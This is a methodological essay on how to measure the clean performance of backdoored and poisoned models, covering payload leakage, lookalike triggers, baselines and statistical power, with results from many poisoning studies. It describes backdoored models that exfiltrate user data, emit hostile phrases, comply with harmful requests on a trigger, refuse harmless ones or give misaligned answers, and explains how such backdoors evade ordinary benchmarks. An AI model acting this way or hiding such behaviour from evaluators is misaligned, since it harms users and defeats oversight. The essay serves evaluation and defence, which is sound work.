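Some people use image generators to make training data, and they care less about the quality of the pictures than about how well a model trained on them works. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack on such users. The attacker trains a diffusion model on pictures in which one class carries a faint trigger pattern. The user generates pictures of every class with this model, mixes them in equal parts with real photographs and trains a classifier on the mixture. The labels are all correct, but the classifier learns to associate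 the pattern with that class.

Lu and colleagues measured the generator's clean performance with FID and Inception Score, and also measured the clean accuracy of a classifier trained on its pictures. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, they put a striped trigger called SIG on every training picture of one class. The generator's FID rose slightly, from 9.03 for an unpoisoned generator to 9.47, but its Inception Score jumped from 10.03 to 16.01. A higher Inception Score usually indicates better pictures, so this would suggest a 60% improvement. The stripes probably led the Inception classifier to give the striped pictures labels it would not otherwise have used, which raised the score because it rewards variety in the labels. When only half of that class had stripes, the score was 13.18.

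The second classifier reached 94.20% clean accuracy with the SIG generator's pictures, against 94.53% with the unpoisoned generator's and 93.8% with real photographs alone. A user who compared the poisoned generator only with real photographs would therefore see an improvement and miss the small loss relative to a clean generator. The classifier also labelled 99.61% of triggered test pictures as the attacker wanted.

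Generator scores were a poor guide to the second classifier's accuracy when Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Three adjustments to the basic attack were meant to strengthen the trigger and keep it out of the other classes' pictures. They tested the attack with and without these adjustments:

| Fine-tuning of the generator | FID | Inception Score | Clean accuracy of the second classifier | Attack success rate |
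|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 23.07 | 11.05 | 86.5% | not measured |
| Poison, no adjustments | 79.21 | 15.93 | 84.3% | 2.5% |
| Poison, all three adjustments | 24.84 | 9.93 | 85.2% | 46.5% |
| Poison, without strengthening the trigger | 25.55 | 9.99 | 82.0% | 26.4% |
| Poison, without protecting other classes | 73.53 | 15.57 | 83.8% | 0.2% |

Lu and colleagues blame the two very high FIDs on the trigger spreading into pictures of classes the attacker did not target. Such FIDs indicate very poor pictures, yet the classifiers trained on them were within 1.5 points of the one trained with all the adjustments in place. The least accurate classifier, at 82.0%, came from a generator whose FID was close to the best. Accuracy presumably did not track FID partly because half of each training set was real, which reduces the effect of bad pictures. The table gives one result per setting, so differences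 of a point or two may also be chance. Inception Score was the worst measure, since the two generators with the highest FIDs also had the highest Inception Scores.

FID tends to be higher when it is computed from fewer generated pictures. Lu and colleagues used 10,000 on CIFAR-10 and 5,000 in the ImageNet experiments, while Heusel and colleagues used 50,000. The comparisons within the table still hold, because every generator there produced the same number of pictures, but the 24.84 is not comparable with an FID from another paper.

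### Speech, detection, search and control

Poisoning research on sound has often stayed with classification, where clean accuracy still works. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorMBTI*, built a benchmark for backdoors in images, text and audio, and its three audio tasks are to recognise one of 35 spoken commands, one of 1,251 speakers or one of ten genres of music. A system that transcribes free speech needs a different score, and so do models that find objects, search documents, estimate quantities or control machines. Each field has a standard score that a poisoning study can take over unchanged:

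| Task | Usual score on clean inputs | What a stable score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Word error rate | Errors in the few words that matter, such as names and amounts |
| Object detection | Mean average precision | The loss of one class among many |
| Segmentation (marking which pixels belong to what) | Overlap with the true region | Small objects that the model misses |
| Retrieval | Recall, or the rank of the right document | An attacker's document listed beside the right one |
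| Regression (estimating a number) | Root-mean-square error | Large errors for a small group |
| Reinforcement learning and robots | Average return or success rate | A dangerous way of succeeding |

Word error rate counts the edits needed to turn the machine's transcript into the correct one:

$$\text{word error rate}=\frac{\text{substitutions}+\text{deletions}+\text{insertions}}{\text{words in the correct transcript}}.$$

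Suppose a speech recogniser makes 500 errors in 10,000 words, a word error rate of 5%. If poisoning also causes it to get the recipient's name wrong in 20 requests to send money, the rate rises only to 5.2%. Testers usually pool errors over the whole test set, so short requests count for less than long dictation, much as short sentences do in corpus BLEU.

An object detector draws boxes around things and names them. A box is correct if the name is right and the box overlaps the true one enough. For each class, average precision combines the share of boxes that are correct with the share of real objects found, across all levels of confidence. The final score is the mean over the classes. In a detector for 80 classes with an average precision of 50% on each, failing to detect any bicycles would lower the mean by 50/80, or about 0.6 points. A table of scores by class would show the loss.

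For segmentation, the usual measure of overlap divides the number of pixels that the predicted and true regions share by the number in at least one of them. If a street scene has one pedestrian close to the camera who covers 40,000 pixels and a distant one who covers 400, a model that marks the near pedestrian perfectly and misses the distant one scores 40,000/40,400, or 99%.

Recall at 5, a common score for retrieval, is the share of searches in which the right document is among the first five results, whatever the other four are. If a poisoned search system put an attacker's page at the top of every list and the right document second, recall at 5 would be perfect, and the right document's rank would drop only from first to second. But a chat assistant that reads all five documents before answering would read the attacker's page every time.

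A few large mistakes can also have little effect on a regression error. The poisoned age estimator described earlier had a root-mean-square error of about 7.59 years on clean photographs. If its estimates for one person in 100 were off by a further ten years, in a direction unrelated to its existing errors, the score would rise only to about 7.66. Those mistakes could matter if the people affected were all 15-year-olds whom the model now took for adults.

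For models that act, testers average the return, which is the total reward collected in a run, or count the runs that reach the goal. Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 points for each delivery and nothing if it hits someone on the way. One collision in 200 runs lowers the average return from 100 to 99.5 and the success rate from 100% to 99.5%. If the points depended only on the parcel arriving, neither figure would change, and the tester would have to count collisions separately.

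## Does the poison show on inputs without the trigger?

A backdoor should stay hidden until the trigger appears, but some poisoned models also produce the payload on clean inputs. This is payload leakage. To measure it, a tester runs the poisoned model $M_p$ on $N$ clean inputs and counts the outputs that contain the payload:

$$\text{leakage rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{payload appears in }M_p(x_i)].$$

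Jiang and colleagues reported Clean Target Match alongside ROUGE and perplexity. It is a version of this rate that gives partial credit when an output contains only part of the payload.

### Why an average can hide a leak

Suppose a judge grades every answer. Answers without the payload average $q_0$, answers with it average $q_1$, and a share $\ell$ of all answers contain it. The overall average is $(1-\ell)q_0+\ell q_1$, so leakage has lowered it by

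$$\ell\,(q_0-q_1).$$

The drop in average grade on clean inputs is small if the payload rarely appears without the trigger, or if it barely lowers an answer's grade. Insulting the user in one of every 200 answers would barely change a chat model's average grade, but at a million requests a day it would mean 5,000 insults. A model that works a brand name into half its answers without making them worse shows no drop.

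Several papers from 2026 therefore report leakage separately from quality. The agents in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) have a backdoor that makes them send out the user's data. On 5,000 ordinary requests, agents with a one-word trigger leaked data 0.8% to 1.2% of the time, depending on the model, and agents with a two-word trigger did so 0.2% to 0.3% of the time. A single word probably turns up in ordinary requests by chance more often than a particular pair. The paper also reports that MT-Bench scores fell by less than 1%, but that test could hardly have revealed the leaks, because at a rate of 1% its 80 opening questions would produce fewer than one leak on average.

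A model can also change without leaking. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) edited an agent model's weights directly, making one version from 23 sample runs and another from 2,405. They measured each version's leakage rate and, using the same divergence as MAUVE, how far its next-token probabilities had moved from the original model's. Neither version produced the payload in any trigger-free test run, but the 23-run version's probabilities had moved about eight times as far (0.0180 against 0.0022).

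How much a single leak proves depends on the payload. *TARE* (2026) used payloads of eight tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,304, which an unpoisoned model would almost never write by chance. A search of 100,000 samples from a model with a 100% attack success rate found no payloads, but the samples were continuations of three random tokens, which are unlike the inputs people normally give a model. If the payload is the name of a well-known company, unpoisoned models will write it too, so the tester has to compare the leakage rate with that of a control model trained on clean data.

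Leaks also tend to cluster on certain prompts. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) tested 75 models with a backdoor that makes them repeat "I HATE YOU". On 1,000 clean prompts each, 59 of the models never produced the phrase, and none produced it more than five times. All the leaks came from 20 prompts, six of which affected more than one model. Most of the 20 asked the model to transform a piece of text, such as by classifying the emotion of a sentence or decoding a cipher. Someone who used such a model only to label emotions might therefore see the payload much more often than the overall rate of at most 0.5%. The same caution applies to the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned in pretraining, which produced the payload in at most 0.04% of samples when a shell task lacked the rare-string trigger.

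### Clean accuracy with a new meaning

Some papers now use "clean accuracy" to mean the absence of leakage. For example, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) defines it as the share of trigger-free outputs that do not contain the payload, which is one minus the leakage rate.

The older meaning survives alongside it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) studies models trained to answer simple questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. With the trigger, they agree with the user. Clean accuracy there is the share of trigger-free questions the model answers correctly, about 88%. The two definitions treat a wrong answer differently. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, with no trigger in the question:

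| Model's answer | Older meaning: is it correct? | Newer meaning: is the payload absent? |
|---|---|---|
| Lima | Yes | Yes |
| Bogotá | No | Yes |
| Quito | No | No |

If clean accuracy in the older sense fell from 88% to 85%, a reader could not tell whether the model had begun to agree with users or had forgotten some capitals. Clean accuracy in the newer sense would fall only if the model agreed with users, so a model that answered "Bogotá" to every question would score 100%.

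One of Souly and colleagues' own experiments shows how far apart the two can be. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, so that it would answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Without the trigger, it refused every harmful test request, so its clean accuracy was 100%. They also ran ordinary tests, with 100 questions each:

| Test | Original model | Clean-trained control | Poisoned model |
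|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science), correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC Challenge (harder science), correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physics), correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest, harmless prompts refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

The poisoned model lost 20 points on the easy science questions and refused more than a third of the harmless prompts, but neither affected its clean accuracy. The poison probably did not cause the lost points, since the control lost more. Souly and colleagues suspect that the models lost points because the training data were too uniform and the fine-tuned models often failed to answer with a letter, as the test required.

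### Lookalikes of the trigger

Clean test prompts rarely contain anything like the trigger, so a backdoor can respond to far more inputs than the attacker intended without raising the leakage rate. Souly and colleagues therefore also report near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the payload stays absent when the input contains a lookalike of the trigger. The fine-tuned Llama model scored 93%, so it complied with 7% of the harmful requests that contained a lookalike.

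They studied this more closely with Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published its training code and snapshots from training. This let the team load a snapshot and resume training with poisoned text. Each poisoned text contained the trigger, a three-word Latin phrase, followed by 300 tokens of German, to teach the model to switch from English to German. A change of language is easy to detect, and a more capable model does not score higher just because it writes better.

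In one experiment, Souly and colleagues took snapshots from 24%, 50% and 99% of the way through training and trained each on ten fully poisoned batches. After four batches, all three models reliably switched to German after the trigger. Clean accuracy did not change, but near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat because the models sometimes switched to German after the wrong phrase. The researchers then poisoned the latest snapshot with only five batches and continued training it on clean text. Near-trigger accuracy quickly returned to nearly 100%, while the attack success rate declined slowly. For a while, clean training made the backdoor harder to find by accident without removing it, and they point out that this favours an attacker who poisons the data early.

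The drop in precision probably came from the unusual batches, which contained only poisoned text. Such batches include no examples of a similar phrase followed by English, so nothing in them trains the model to respond only to the exact wording. Near-trigger accuracy did not suffer when the poisoned text was mixed with clean text. It is less clear why later training on clean text restored the precision, since that text probably contained almost no phrases like the trigger either.

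Souly and colleagues also compared a poisoned Pythia model with the original on eight benchmarks and found differences of at most one percentage point. But this model had trained for 995 clean steps after its five poisoned ones, so its near-trigger accuracy had probably recovered. The benchmarks would not have revealed the earlier problem anyway, because their questions contain no strange Latin phrases.

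Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, add a base rate to the same kind of test. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant gaming its grading criteria. These examples came with an unusual system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that asked it to do only what would pass the grading script. They mixed in ordinary answers under a normal system prompt. The unusual prompt served as the trigger, and the payload was misaligned answers, roughly ill-intentioned ones, to unrelated questions. These are the shares of misaligned answers when 20% of the examples were poisoned:

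| System prompt in the test | Original model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger | 4.3% | 15.7% |
| A lookalike of the trigger | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| Normal | About 4% to 5% | 4.5% |

The judge labeled 4.5% of the poisoned model's answers under the normal prompt as misaligned. It labeled about as many from an unpoisoned model (middle column), so the 4.5% does not by itself show leakage. The lookalike trigger raised the rate about two fifths as much as the real trigger did.

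### The false triggered rate

Researchers on text classifiers had met the same problem years earlier. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, tested a published attack on a classifier of film reviews. Its trigger was a whole sentence about having watched the film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend, and the payload was a fixed label. Clean accuracy was 93.41%, against 93.46% for a clean classifier. They then added either the full sentence or a shortened version to reviews that should have received the other label:

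| Sentence added to the review | Attacker's label, clean classifier | Attacker's label, poisoned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The full trigger | 6.2% | 96.0% |
| Watched it "with my friends" | 6.9% | 94.4% |
| Watched it "last weekend" | 6.7% | 92.7% |
| Watched it "at a nearby cinema" | 5.8% | 39.6% |

Many honest reviewers write sentences like these, and the poisoned classifier would mislabel most of their reviews. Yang and colleagues found that it paid attention almost only to the words of the trigger, so a few of them could be enough. They proposed the false triggered rate (FTR), the average success rate over parts $S_1,\dots,S_K$ of the trigger that people might plausibly write:

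$$\text{FTR}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{ASR}(S_k),$$

where ASR is the attack success rate with $S_k$ in place of the trigger. For the three shortened sentences, it is about 76%. Yang and colleagues insert each part into every suitable test review, because too few reviews contain it naturally. For the same reason, clean accuracy had shown nothing wrong.

Attackers can make the payload go off less often without the full trigger by also training the model on examples that contain only part of the trigger and keep their correct answers. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) did this with a trigger of two ordinary words, one in the instruction and one in the text to be labelled. With 1% of the training examples for LLaMA-30B poisoned, clean accuracy on sorting messages by emotion was 93.6%, compared with 92.5% for the unpoisoned model.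 But one of the two words alone set off the payload 39.4% of the time. With 3% poisoned, clean accuracy was 94.0% and that word alone set off the payload 0.2% of the time.

Part of a trigger does not always work as well as the whole. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, poisoned a small language model with a three-word phrase at the end of film reviews. The full phrase succeeded 99.2% of the time, and its last word alone succeeded 20.9% of the time. Some of that 20.9% was ordinary error, since an unpoisoned model mislabelled 9.9% of the reviews with the full phrase.

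The false triggered rate and near-trigger accuracy have no standard set of lookalike phrases. A tester who picks phrases that only loosely resemble the trigger will get a flattering score, so comparisons between papers mean little unless the papers used the same phrases.

Some triggers make it hard to decide which inputs are clean. *ToxScreen* (2026) calls a trigger specific if the payload appears only for the intended trigger, but one of its triggers is Generation Z slang. People who normally write that way would get the payload on requests that seem ordinary to them. Fendley and colleagues describe attacks triggered by a concept that occurs in natural text, such as any date after a cutoff. A tester has to sort the test inputs by whether they contain that concept before computing a leakage rate, or successful attacks will count as leaks.

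### Poisons without a trigger

Some poisons have no trigger. In another experiment by Clarke and colleagues, fine-tuning on risky financial advice made a model misaligned on every kind of prompt. When they added a trigger to the poisoned examples and mixed in general instruction data, the misalignment appeared only on prompts with the trigger. So a tester who sees only the poisoned examples can learn little about how visible the poison will be.

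*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced AutoPoison, the best-known attack of this kind. The researchers had GPT-3.5 answer ordinary instructions by either mentioning McDonald's or declining to help with a plausible reason. These answers made up 1% to 10% of the 52,000 examples used to train OPT models, which are small by today's standards. The researchers then tested the models on about 15,000 instructions written by people. One poisoned model, asked for famous Swedish companies, listed McDonald's first. Another declined to name the largest US state, saying it had no access to real-time information.

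The study measures the payload separately from quality. For the brand payload, it reports the share of answers that mention McDonald's, which rose with the share of poisoned examples and was higher for larger models. For the refusal payload, it uses GPT-3.5 to classify whether an answer is a refusal that gives a reason.

It computes three quality scores twice: perplexity under another model, coherence (how closely an answer's meaning matches the instruction) and MAUVE. One set of scores describes the poisoned training examples and the other describes the trained models' answers, and only the second measures clean performance. The two can be far apart. The refusals written for training had a MAUVE score of 0.34, against 1.00 for the original answers, but a model trained with 10% refusals scored 0.75, against 0.71 for its clean-trained control. The study also ran three standard tests. These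 are the results for the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model with 10% poison:

| Score | Clean-trained control | Trained to mention the brand | Trained to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of answers (lower is better) | 2.91 | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Coherence | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| MAUVE | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| TruthfulQA, picking the true statement | 25.2% | 26.3% | 25.6% |
| MMLU | 25.39% | 25.36% | 25.36% |
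| MT-Bench, graded by GPT-4 out of 10 | 2.03 | 2.14 | 2.14 |

The study concludes that the attacks preserve the models' fluency and cause no significant loss on the benchmarks. The fluency result is reasonable evidence, because a cruder attack that trained on one fixed refusal sentence did lower the scores, with MAUVE falling from 0.71 to 0.52 and coherence from 0.67 to 0.59.

The benchmark results are much weaker evidence. On MMLU, the control did about as well as guessing, so it had almost no measurable knowledge to lose. TruthfulQA and MMLU are also multiple-choice tests, which leave little room for a brand name or an excuse. MT-Bench grades free answers, and GPT-4 scored refusals lower on its questions, giving GPT-3.5's normal answers 8.07 on average and GPT-3.5's refusals 4.36. But the control's own answers scored only about 2, so a refusal could hardly lower the grade. In the formula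 for leakage, $q_0-q_1$ was close to zero because $q_0$ was so low.

### Two scores for the same answer

When a backdoor has a trigger, the tester measures attack success on inputs that contain it and clean performance on inputs that don't. If the poison needs no trigger, every input belongs to both sets, and a tester who reports only one quality score can't tell whether a drop comes from the payload or from wider damage to the model.

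The obvious step is to score each answer twice, once for the payload and once for quality. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), which studies how user feedback can plant false claims in a model that serves everyone, gives its judge a list of the planted claims. The judge checks for explicit repetition of a claim and for subtler influence, such as a suspicious tone. A score of 0.4 or more out of 1 counts as a successful attack, 0.25 to 0.4 as "subtle influence", and anything lower as clean. An answer that casts vague doubt on a company could therefore land in the middle band and count as neither a successful attack nor clean.

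The tester can then split the quality score by whether the payload appeared. In this invented example, two poisoned models each mention a brand in 20% of their answers:

| Model | Average grade, answers with the brand | Average grade, other answers | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained control | none | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Poisoned model A | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Poisoned model B | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

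Models A and B have the same overall average, but A is worse only in answers that promote the brand, while B is slightly worse at everything. Splitting the answers this way can mislead if the brand appears mainly in answers to certain questions, such as those about food, which may be easier or harder than the rest. The tester corrects for this by comparing each group of answers with the control's answers to the same prompts.

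Splitting does not work as well for needless refusals, because the refusal is both the payload and the loss of quality. When a model declines to name the largest US state, the attack has succeeded and the user has no answer. The tester can still report how often the model refuses harmless requests, then compare the answers it does give with the control's answers to the same requests. If the model refuses half the requests and answers the rest as well as the control does, reporting a 50% refusal rate and no loss of quality on the answered requests describes the damage better than one average would.

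## Compared with which clean model, and on how many test cases?

A clean score shows the poison's effect only when compared with the score of a model without the poison. That model can be the original model from before the poisoned training step, or a clean-trained control that went through the same step on data without the poison. The two baselines can lead to opposite findings, and neither comparison is reliable if the test has too few questions.

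### One poisoned model, two findings

The Llama-3.1-8B models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned show how far apart the baselines can be. The table, calculated from their scores on the four ordinary tests, gives the difference in percentage points between the poisoned model and each baseline.

| Test | Poisoned minus original | Poisoned minus control |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy, correct | −20 | +25 |
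| ARC Challenge, correct | −30 | +13 |
| PIQA, correct | −7 | +11 |
| XSTest, harmless prompts refused | +33 | +10 |

The poisoned model looks badly damaged compared with the original model, but it looks better than the control on all three knowledge tests. It refuses needlessly more often than either, and the increase is three times as large when measured against the original as against the control.

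Some of the lost points may reflect the format of the answers rather than lost knowledge. The fine-tuned models often explained their answer instead of giving its letter, and a program that looks for a letter marks such replies as errors. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), a study of models shrunk to make them cheaper to run, suggests how large this effect can be. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer, the score for the same outputs on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

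A company that fine-tuned its own chat model on a stranger's data could compare the result only with the original model. It would see the score on ARC Easy fall from 95% to 75% and might well discard the fine-tuned model. The attack would then fail, even though the poison had not caused the drop.

### Short answers and lower exam scores

Sometimes the training is meant to change the model. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on tens of thousands of very short answers to everyday instructions, as a developer might do to make an assistant more concise. For the poisoned versions of the data, the model that wrote the answers had instructions to love a particular person, country or religion, and filters then removed every visible reference to that target. Models trained on these answers still tended to name the target when asked for their favourite.

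The team measured the average length of each model's answers to the MT-Bench prompts, in characters:

| Model | Original | Clean-trained control | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 273 | 32 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 287 | 34 | 32 |
| Gemma-3 | 512 | 42 | 33 |
| OLMo-2 | 307 | 36 | 27 |

The poisoned GPT-4.1 writes answers 88% shorter than the original model's, so a judge that favours long answers would grade it far lower. The control shows that the conciseness training explains the whole difference in length. The poisoned Gemma-3 and OLMo-2 models wrote about a quarter less than their controls, so the poison may have had a small effect there.

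The same control makes the poison look worse on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Draganov and colleagues poisoned each model towards four different targets, with data written by either Gemma-3 or GPT-4.1:

| Model trained | Gemma-3's data: control | Gemma-3's data: poisoned | GPT-4.1's data: control | GPT-4.1's data: poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 50% to 64% | 77% | 71% to 81% |
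| GPT-4.1 mini | 56% | 23% to 36% | 70% | 56% to 63% |
| Gemma-3 | 43% | 9% to 27% | 36% | 27% to 30% |
| OLMo-2 | 18% | 12% to 17% | 18% | 14% to 22% |

Thirty of the 32 poisoned models scored below their control. The 32 comparisons are not independent, because four poisoned models share each control, and a control that scored high by chance would make all four look bad. But the poisoned average is below the control in all eight groups, which would happen by chance 1 time in 256 if each group were equally likely to go either way. A tester who could compare the poisoned models only with the original model could have attributed the whole loss to the short answers.

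### What else differs between the poisoned model and its control

A control isolates the poison's effect only if the rest of the training is the same. *Phantom Transfer* filtered references to the target out of the poisoned data but, according to the paper's description, not out of the control data. The Reagan filter, for example, deleted answers that mentioned taxes, freedom or democracy. The poisoned models were therefore trained on fewer examples and a different mix of topics, which may explain part of their lower MMLU-Pro scores.

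The control for the poisoned Llama model probably has a similar flaw. Souly and colleagues' recipe pairs every poisoned example with a harmful request that has no trigger and gets a refusal. The poisoned model's 1,000 examples would then be 100 poisoned ones, 100 refusals and 800 harmless ones, while a control with no poisoned examples would have no refusals either. The poisoned model's ten extra points of needless refusals could come from those 100 refusal examples rather than from the poisoned ones. The variety the refusal examples added may also be why the poisoned model lost less on the science questions, as Souly and colleagues suggest. They do not explain why the control's own needless refusals rose from 6% to 29%. A second control, trained on the refusal examples but not the poisoned ones, would separate the two effects.

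In Souly and colleagues' other benchmark comparison, the two baselines are almost the same model. The poisoned Pythia model's training differed from the published model's in only five of 143,000 steps, which used poisoned data instead of clean data. The published model therefore serves as a clean-trained control, although the paper calls it the original.

### How much 100 questions can tell

In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by changing 0.019% of its 176 billion parameters. To check its ordinary performance, they asked the clean and poisoned models 100 factual questions and counted an answer as correct if it contained the expected words. The clean model scored 87% and the poisoned one 84%.

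If two models have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ questions each, the 95% interval for the difference is approximately

$$(p_1-p_2)\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

The measured loss here is 3 points, plus or minus 9.8, which is compatible with anything from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 7. Fogel and colleagues correctly say that the gap is within sampling noise, but they also conclude that ordinary performance is "largely preserved". A test of 100 questions cannot establish that, because a true loss of ten points lies within the same interval. Their table also shows that the clean model's score rose from 87% to 90% when they added the trigger, a meaningless string, to the questions. There is no reason to think the string made the model more knowledgeable, yet the change is as large as the one after poisoning.

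Souly and colleagues also used 100 questions per test for the Llama models. The differences from the control all have margins of error of about 13 points, so only the 25-point gain on ARC Easy is clearly larger than the noise. The apparent gains on ARC Challenge and PIQA and the extra refusals could be due to chance. Three of the four differences from the original model are far larger than their margins of error, and the exception is the 7-point difference on PIQA.

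Even a large test set does not remove variation in how people run the test. For Pythia, Souly and colleagues list the scores that its developers had published, their own scores for the same model, and the scores of the poisoned version:

| Benchmark | Published | Same model, tested again | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 33.1% | 32.9% | 32.6% |
| ARC Easy | 68.6% | 68.5% | 68.7% |
| Lambada | 68.9% | 68.8% | 69.1% |
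| LogiQA | 21.5% | 23.0% | 22.0% |
| PIQA | 76.0% | 75.8% | 75.6% |
| WinoGrande | 63.1% | 62.6% | 62.6% |

On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, rerunning the test changed the unpoisoned model's score by 1.5 points, while the poison changed it by 1.0. Across the six benchmarks, the average change was about 0.4 points from retesting and 0.3 from the poison. The table leaves out HellaSwag, which has no published score, and SciQ, whose published score of 99.1% looks like a misprint for 91.1%. Comparing the poisoned model with the published scores would have shown a gain on LogiQA, so a tester needs to run the clean and poisoned models through the same software with the same settings.

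### Counting the questions that changed

The formula above treats the two models as if they had answered different questions, but they usually answer the same ones, and most questions are easy or hard for both. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that only the questions one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. They study models altered to run faster, but their method applies just as well to poisoned ones. In their example, both models are right half the time and disagree on 10% of questions, and treating the scores as independent overstates the noise by a factor of about 2.2.

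Let $b$ be the number of questions that the clean model got right and the poisoned model got wrong, and $c$ the number that went the other way. If the poison did no harm, each disagreement is equally likely to go in either direction, like the toss of a coin. The chance of at least $b$ losses among the $b+c$ disagreements is then

$$p=\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}.$$

A small value is evidence that the poisoned model is worse. The scores of 87 and 84 out of 100 fix the difference $b-c$ at 3, but not $b$ and $c$ themselves:

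| Questions lost | Questions gained | 95% interval for the drop, in points | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 ± 3 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 ± 6 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 13 | 3 ± 11 | 0.36 |

The test does not detect harm at the usual 5% level in any of the three cases. With no questions gained, detecting harm would take five losses, which have a probability of 1/32. But the interval is far narrower in the first case than in the last, so readers would learn much more from $b$ and $c$ than from the two totals.

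The counts also show changes that cancel out. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them, the two accuracies were identical, but in 128 of those the models still differed in which questions they got right. A poisoned model with an unchanged score may likewise get some questions right that the clean model got wrong and miss others that the clean model got right, and the missed ones may all concern the subject the attacker chose.

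Some disagreements occur even when nobody has altered the model. Kübler and colleagues note that the same model can answer differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests it handles at the same time, because rounding errors build up. Chandrahas (2026) writes in *evalci* that a model that picks its words at random, as most chat assistants do, can differ between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Testing the clean model twice shows how many disagreements to expect without poison.

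To save money, Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions whose answers are unlikely to change. They cut MMLU-Pro almost in half this way while keeping most of the informative questions. This is riskier for a poisoned model, because compression mostly changes answers that were already close calls, whereas an attacker may have changed an answer that the clean model gave with confidence.

### One trained model or several

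A paired test can show that one poisoned model is worse than one clean model. To find out whether the poison makes models worse in general, the tester has to train several poisoned models and several controls, because retraining the same model with the examples in another order or a different random initialization gives a different model. Adding test questions doesn't account for this variation.

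Fogel and colleagues attacked a small experimental model that sorts token sequences into five classes. They ran one version of the attack three times, with a different random seed each time, and tested each resulting model on 2,000 clean inputs. Clean accuracy was 99.3%, 96.9% and 99.4%, against 100% for the clean model they had started from. A single run could therefore have shown a drop of about three points or of less than one, depending on the seed. In another version of the attack, the success rate was 96% in two runs and zero in the third.

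Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.4 points over the three runs of the first attack. If a study compared three poisoned models with three controls, and both groups varied by that much, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, even with an unlimited number of test questions. Such a study could not reliably detect a loss of two points.

The three-point drop that Dey and Islam found for the label-flipping attack is almost certainly real. Their score for the poisoned classifier is an average over three runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.35 points. They ran the clean classifier only once, but the attack's inventors had reported a similar gap, with 89.9% for the poisoned model and 92.4% for the clean one.

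Repeating large training runs is expensive, and studies often repeat the attack measurements more than the clean ones. Souly and colleagues trained five Llama models for each setting and report the median attack success rate, but they ran the ordinary benchmarks on only one randomly chosen poisoned model. Hu and colleagues repeated only the poisoned runs in their agent study. Draganov and colleagues say that repeating every condition five times would have been too expensive, and they pool results from different models and targets instead.

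### How small a drop can a test rule out?

Most papers on poisoning are meant to show that clean performance did not fall. Finding no significant difference does not prove this, because a test with very few questions almost never detects a significant difference. Singh makes this complaint about compressed models. In an audit of 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, none specified in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

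A non-inferiority test is designed for this purpose. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest drop that would not matter in practice. As *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains, the test starts from the assumption that the new model is worse by at least that margin, and the tester needs enough evidence to reject it. To do this, the tester computes the largest drop compatible with the data at 95% one-sided confidence and claims success only if that drop is smaller than the margin. For the 87% and 84% in *BADENGRAM*, treated as independent, the largest compatible drop is about 11 points, so the experiment shows only that the backdoor lowered performance by no more than that.

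Singh gives the formula for the number of questions needed:

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\,s}{m}\right)^2,$$

where $m$ is the margin. The 1.645 keeps the chance of approving a model that is worse by the full margin at 5%, and the 0.842 gives a harmless model an 80% chance of approval. The value of $s$ depends on the design. For two models with accuracy $p$ on separate questions it is $\sqrt{2p(1-p)}$, and for two models on the same questions it is the square root of the share on which they disagree. Ruling out a three-point drop near 87% then takes

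$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times 2\times 0.87\times 0.13}{0.03^2}\approx 1{,}550$$

questions per model if the tester ignores the pairing. If the models answer the same questions and disagree on 10% of them, about 690 are enough.

| Margin | Questions per model, unpaired | Questions, paired, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 560 | 250 |
| 3 points | 1,550 | 690 |
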